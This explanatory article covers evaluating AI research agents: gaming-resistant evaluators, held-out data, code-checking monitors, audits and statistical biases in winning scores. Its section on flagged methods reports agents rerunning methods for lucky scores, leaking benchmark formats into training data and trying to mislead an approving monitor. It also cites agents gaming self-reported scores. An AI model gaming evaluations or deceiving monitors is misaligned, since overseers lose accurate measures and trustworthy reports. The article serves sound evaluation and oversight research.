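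Estimates from different studies are hard to compare even for the same tasks. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, while 37.1% of the passes in his own study involved cheating. The figures differ partly because NIST's covers all logs and his covers only passes, but the models and the auditing also differed. All such figures include only the cheating that was detected, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own rates as lower bounds.

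## Building an evaluator that is harder to game, and reading its scores correctly

Agents keep finding hacks that nobody predicted, so an evaluator needs protections that work without a complete list of possible hacks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes an evaluator with several such protections.

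The agents tried to train ten alignment failures out of language models, including deception (stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure) and sycophancy (giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. An agent proposed a training program, which ran for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator then tested the trained model and posted the score on a leaderboard that all five agents could read. This loop repeated for up to 48 hours.

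### Several benchmarks and one score

An agent that optimises a single benchmark can learn its quirks instead of fixing the failure, so each failure has three to five. For each benchmark, the evaluator computes the closed fraction, which is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closes:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

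It then combines the fractions by their geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. In an invented example:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.2 |

$$G = (0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2)^{1/3} \approx 0.45.$$

The ordinary average would be 0.53. If the method leaves C at 0.80, C's closed fraction is zero, which makes the product and the total zero. The ordinary average would still be 0.47, so an agent scored that way could do well while ignoring C. The evaluator also sets the total to zero if any benchmark falls below its baseline.

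The geometric mean exaggerates small gains near zero. If C has 200 questions, one extra correct answer raises its closed fraction from 0 to 0.025 and the total from 0 to 0.22. A low positive score is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Chen and colleagues separately audited a deception method from the bottom of the leaderboard and found that the model trained with it behaved worse than the untrained model.

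The sycophancy results show how the hardest benchmark limits the overall score. The best method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was 26.4%, which implies that it closed only about 8% of the gap on the third.

Chen and colleagues also tested teams without this safeguard. They scored one team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two other prompt injection benchmarks. Three larger teams, each scored on one jailbreak benchmark, had the same problem. Every team improved its own score, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

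Combining benchmarks helps only if they measure different things and have correct answers. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check the labels, the behaviour it elicits and its overlap with other benchmarks. This check can catch a badly broken benchmark but can miss a moderate error rate. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no wrong label about 7% of the time.

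### Hidden test data

In Anthropic's April study, agents submitted predictions and could use the returned scores to work out some of the hidden answers. In the August study, they submitted a trained model instead, and the evaluator ran it on questions they never saw. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks and the model's baseline on each, as a human researcher would.

One additional benchmark for each failure doesn't count toward the score. The operating system prevents the agents' user account from reading that benchmark's data, so the protection doesn't depend on the agents obeying an instruction. This held-out benchmark has to test the same mechanism as the scored ones, but in a different setting. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms of deception, and a fix for one may not work on the other.

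The held-out benchmark for hallucination is a separate dataset, while the one for power seeking is a set of new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. Success on the new games is weaker evidence of generalisation because they share their format and scoring with the old ones.

### A description frozen before the results

Each agent writes a short paper about its method before training starts. The paper must give the motivation, at least five related works, the training objective as an equation, the data and the settings. The system publishes this text unchanged with the score, so the agent can't revise its account of the method to suit the result.

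However, the frozen paper includes no predicted result. It explains why the method should work, but doesn't give a minimum effect or a result that would count against that explanation. It is therefore a fixed record of what the agent did, but it doesn't make the explanation a testable hypothesis. If a deception method succeeds, it may be for a reason other than the stated mechanism.

A frozen description is useful only if the code matches it, and in the papers that Meng and colleagues audited, it often didn't. One monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy behaviour from a stronger model. Another compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or the paper omits something needed to reproduce the method. Approval covers only that exact code, so an agent that edits it afterwards has to apply again.

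Both checks run before the evaluator scores a method, so a rejected method cannot reach the leaderboard and influence later proposals. The main weakness is that the first monitor uses the same model as the agents, so it may make the same mistakes.

### A capability test with low power

Training can remove a fault by damaging the model. For example, a model that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one. The evaluator therefore gives each trained model 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts that test whether it follows instructions. It disqualifies a method if, on any of these tests, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lies entirely below the interval for the untrained model's score.

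This rule catches only large drops. At 70% accuracy on 200 prompts, each interval extends about 6.4 points on either side, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the accuracies are about 12.7 points apart. Chen and colleagues put the smallest drop the test reliably rejects at roughly 11 to 13 points. They describe the test as ruling out a collapse, not certifying that capability is unchanged.

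Accuracy at following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12.0 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but all ten are hard to explain that way, even though some of the methods share a starting model, so it would be misleading to summarize the results as "no significant loss".

A better rule would directly test the difference between the two models' scores. With the same 200 prompts, a drop of about 9 points would be significant even if the two sets of answers were independent. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would usually detect smaller drops. The evaluator could also accept a method only if the data rule out a loss of more than, say, 5 points. That would need more prompts, but it would justify a claim that the method preserves capability.

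A test also protects only the abilities it measures. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers added a check for whether submissions refused too many harmless requests. This check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.02 but failed the check, while the best one that passed reached 21.61. Without the check, a model that refused too many harmless requests would have ranked first.

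### An audit that played no part in choosing the method

The last safeguard is Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the fault in conversation. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this and also rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers ran the audit only after they had chosen the method with the best held-out score from the leaders on the leaderboard, so luck in the audit's ratings could not have influenced which method they reported.

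The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. But a higher score on the leaderboard did not always mean a better audit. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking:

| Audit rating (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
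| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Methods in the top half may differ mostly by luck or by skill at the particular benchmarks, or the audit may be too coarse to detect further gains. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

An extra run on sycophancy also shows why a separate audit is useful. In this run, a judge model rejected proposals it rated as not novel enough. The winning method scored higher on the benchmarks than the winner of the ordinary run but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

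Petri loses this advantage when its ratings are the target. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve Petri ratings on all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result is promising, but the 65% is biased upward, like any other winning score.

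### Results, and a comparison with 28 researchers

The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the scored benchmarks, the figures that Chen and colleagues give for the winning methods vary widely:

| Failure | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
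| Prompt injection | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented each idea faithfully and trained it with three random seeds. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

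Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the human researchers, who never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. An idea that failed the capability test scored zero, even if a small adjustment would have fixed it. The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours of trial and feedback to beat the best human idea, and their final figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine those methods.

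Anthropic's summary of the study also reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the human researchers 20%. These figures are easy to misread because the 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average over all six human ideas. The difference between the best methods is much smaller. Anthropic says the agents' best deception method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so if the agents' method closed 82% of the gap, the human one closed about 68%.

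### The 39 flagged methods

After each run, another monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

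If the monitor caught only half of the cases, the true rate is 4.9%. Estimating its miss rate would require records with known cheating, like those in HackBench. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because this model's intentions still tend to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

A low rate also doesn't show that the winning scores are accurate, because honestly testing 150 equally good variants inflates the top score as much as rerunning one method 150 times.

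### The best of 150 scores

If 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value. Suppose every method raises three benchmarks of 200 questions each from 50% to 80%, which closes 60% of the gap. The noise in the combined score then has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, so the top-scoring method will on average appear to close about 68 or 69% of the gap.

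Real methods differ in quality, which reduces the bias because the winner is then more likely to be a good method. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. Let $e$ be the standard deviation of the noise that differs between methods, $s$ the standard deviation of their true quality, and $\kappa$ the average maximum of that many draws from a standard bell curve. On fresh test data, the winner's score is too high by an average of

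$$\kappa\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

With $\kappa = 2.6$, $e = 3.3$ and $s = 0$, the bias is about 8.6 points. If true quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the bias falls to less than 3. Methods that get the same questions right by luck share part of their noise, and the shared part doesn't help any of them beat the others. The bias in the August scores could therefore be well below 8 points, and it can't be determined from the number of attempts alone.

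A loop that keeps every apparent improvement also selects for luck. Suppose a change really lowers accuracy by 3 points, and the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 3 points. The change will still look like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, the apparent gain will average about 1.6 points. This matters because most changes are harmful. When Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements.

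Scores were inflated much more when the test set was small. In a study with hypotheses fixed in advance, loops that reused 16 test questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an established prompt optimiser, also produced inflated scores. Starting from its own best program, with 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

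Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better final programs in these loops, but remeasuring the final gain on fresh data corrected the average bias in the reported gain. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions took a tenth as much work as evaluating the candidates in the loop with 16 questions, and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Detecting gains of only a few points would take a few hundred questions.

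Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, point out that the winner's score may also measure the wrong thing. It shows how well one output did on the data used to choose it, but someone who plans to repeat a search needs to know how well its chosen output usually performs on new data. Their procedure freezes a shortlist when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure the result. It reports a confidence interval for each search budget. The interval covers only the frozen shortlist, so it doesn't show how much the result would change if the whole search ran again.

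### When held-out data stops being a test

In the August study, the researchers used the held-out benchmark for two purposes. They first used it to show that the top method on each leaderboard beats the untrained model, which is a proper test because they had already fixed that method. They then used the same benchmark to choose a method for the audit, and Chen and colleagues correctly describe it as validation data for that choice. If three equally good methods are compared, the best held-out score will be about 0.85 standard deviations of noise too high. This bias is smaller than for the best of 150, but the winning score is no longer an unbiased estimate of that method's performance.

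*AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which AI agents competed on machine learning tasks with medal thresholds. Picking each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to repeated use of the same validation data. But picking the highest test score also favors lucky entries, so choosing by validation score probably lowers the medal rate by less than the gap suggests.

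Repeated use often does less damage than these examples suggest. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested research agents on eight datasets, from census records to language modelling. In one experiment, an agent that saw only whether each model beat its previous best, not by how much, did as well as an agent that saw full scores.

Such limited feedback gives the agent little to overfit. If an agent submits 50 models and improves on its best seven times, counting the first submission, there are about $N = 14$ million possible patterns of yes and no. With $n$ validation examples, the gap between validation and true accuracy is then, with high probability, at most

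$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error. For $n = 5{,}000$ and the researchers' choice of $\delta$, the bound is 4.7 points. With 200 examples it would be about 23 points, too wide to be useful. This helps reconcile the two sets of findings, because Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples per dataset, while Hu and Tang saw the worst inflation with 16.

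Bertran and colleagues also had a fresh agent rebuild a method from a short description, without the validation data or the original code. Descriptions of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, were usually enough to recover the original performance. When agents were given direct access to the validation data and told to maximise the score by any means, the extra gains disappeared in the rebuilt versions. This check identified every model that exploited the validation data and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones. The check could suit the August system, which already has a frozen description of each method, though those descriptions are much longer and could carry more information about the benchmarks.

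### What a percentage of the gap hides

Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% closes half of the gap to a perfect score, and so does raising it from 90% to 95%. The first change corrects 25 answers in every 100 and the second corrects five. A smaller gap also makes the score more sensitive to noise, as with the score in Anthropic's April study. Chen and colleagues limited this problem by using only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored below 90%.

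The 96% for reward hacking and the 26% for sycophancy come from different benchmarks with different baselines, so they don't show that reward hacking is nearly solved or easier to fix in general. The formula also assumes that a score of 100% is attainable, which may not be true if some of the labels are wrong. Reports should give the raw scores before and after training alongside the percentage.

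### What to report with a score

The October 2026 survey of evaluation practice by Zhang and colleagues recommends that reports state the task, the intended claim, how results are scored and combined, and the resources and attempts allowed. Two of its examples show why the number of attempts matters. On machine learning competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview reached a medal threshold in 16.9% of single attempts, but when given eight attempts per task, it did so at least once on 34.1% of tasks. In another benchmark, the 32-hour human result was the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, not one person's work over 32 hours.

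Combining the survey's advice with the problems above gives a short list. The last column applies it to the August study.

| Item | What to state | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | All methods tried, including rejected ones | 44 to 221 per failure |
| Budget | Computing, time and access to feedback | About 30 minutes on one processor per method; up to 48 hours for five agents |
| Selection rule | Which data decided which method to report | Leaderboard score, then the held-out benchmark for the audited method |
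| Uncertainty | Intervals that allow for choosing the winner | Intervals for individual tests; an acknowledged but uncorrected bias in the winning score |
| Fresh replication | The winner's score after new training runs, on unused questions | Tests on a held-out benchmark, in audits and on larger models |
| Scope of transfer | Where the method worked, failed or went untested | Larger open models tested; effects of extensive later training untested |

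Fresh replication should come after the selection rule has picked a winner, and the report should include the result even if it is disappointing. Otherwise, replication becomes another round of selection. For the August methods, this would mean retraining each winner with several new seeds and testing it on unused questions from the scored benchmarks. That would distinguish a lucky original score from a failure to transfer.

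### Five levels of claim

Zhang and colleagues also sort evaluations by the strongest claim they can support. For a paper about label smoothing, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface plausibility | The output resembles research | The paper is well organised and has a convincing results table |
| 2. Task correctness | The output passes specified checks | A separate evaluator obtains the same accuracies on hidden pictures |
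| 3. Process-grounded competence | Checked records explain how the system reached its result | The code and logs confirm all four kinds of training run |
| 4. Human- or utility-calibrated performance | The score relates to the judgements or outcomes of a defined group | Experts with the same budget do no better, or engineers who use the method get better classifiers |
| 5. Scientific contribution | The work advances its field | The result is new, well supported, correctly interpreted and confirmed by others |

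Most of the evaluations the survey classifies reach the second level, and it places none at the fifth. The third level requires someone to check the records, not just store them. In one benchmark for complete research projects, 16% of the judgements about required steps were cases where the paper appeared to satisfy the requirement but the code or other files contradicted it.

The levels are a guide to interpretation, not a validated scale, and one study can support claims at several of them. The benchmark gains in the August study are second-level evidence, and the checks of code against description add some third-level evidence. The human comparison does not reach the fourth level as a measure of research ability, because only the agents could learn from their scores. A fifth-level claim would also have to show what is new about the winning methods, and on sycophancy, 98% of the agents'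 proposals relied on one published technique.
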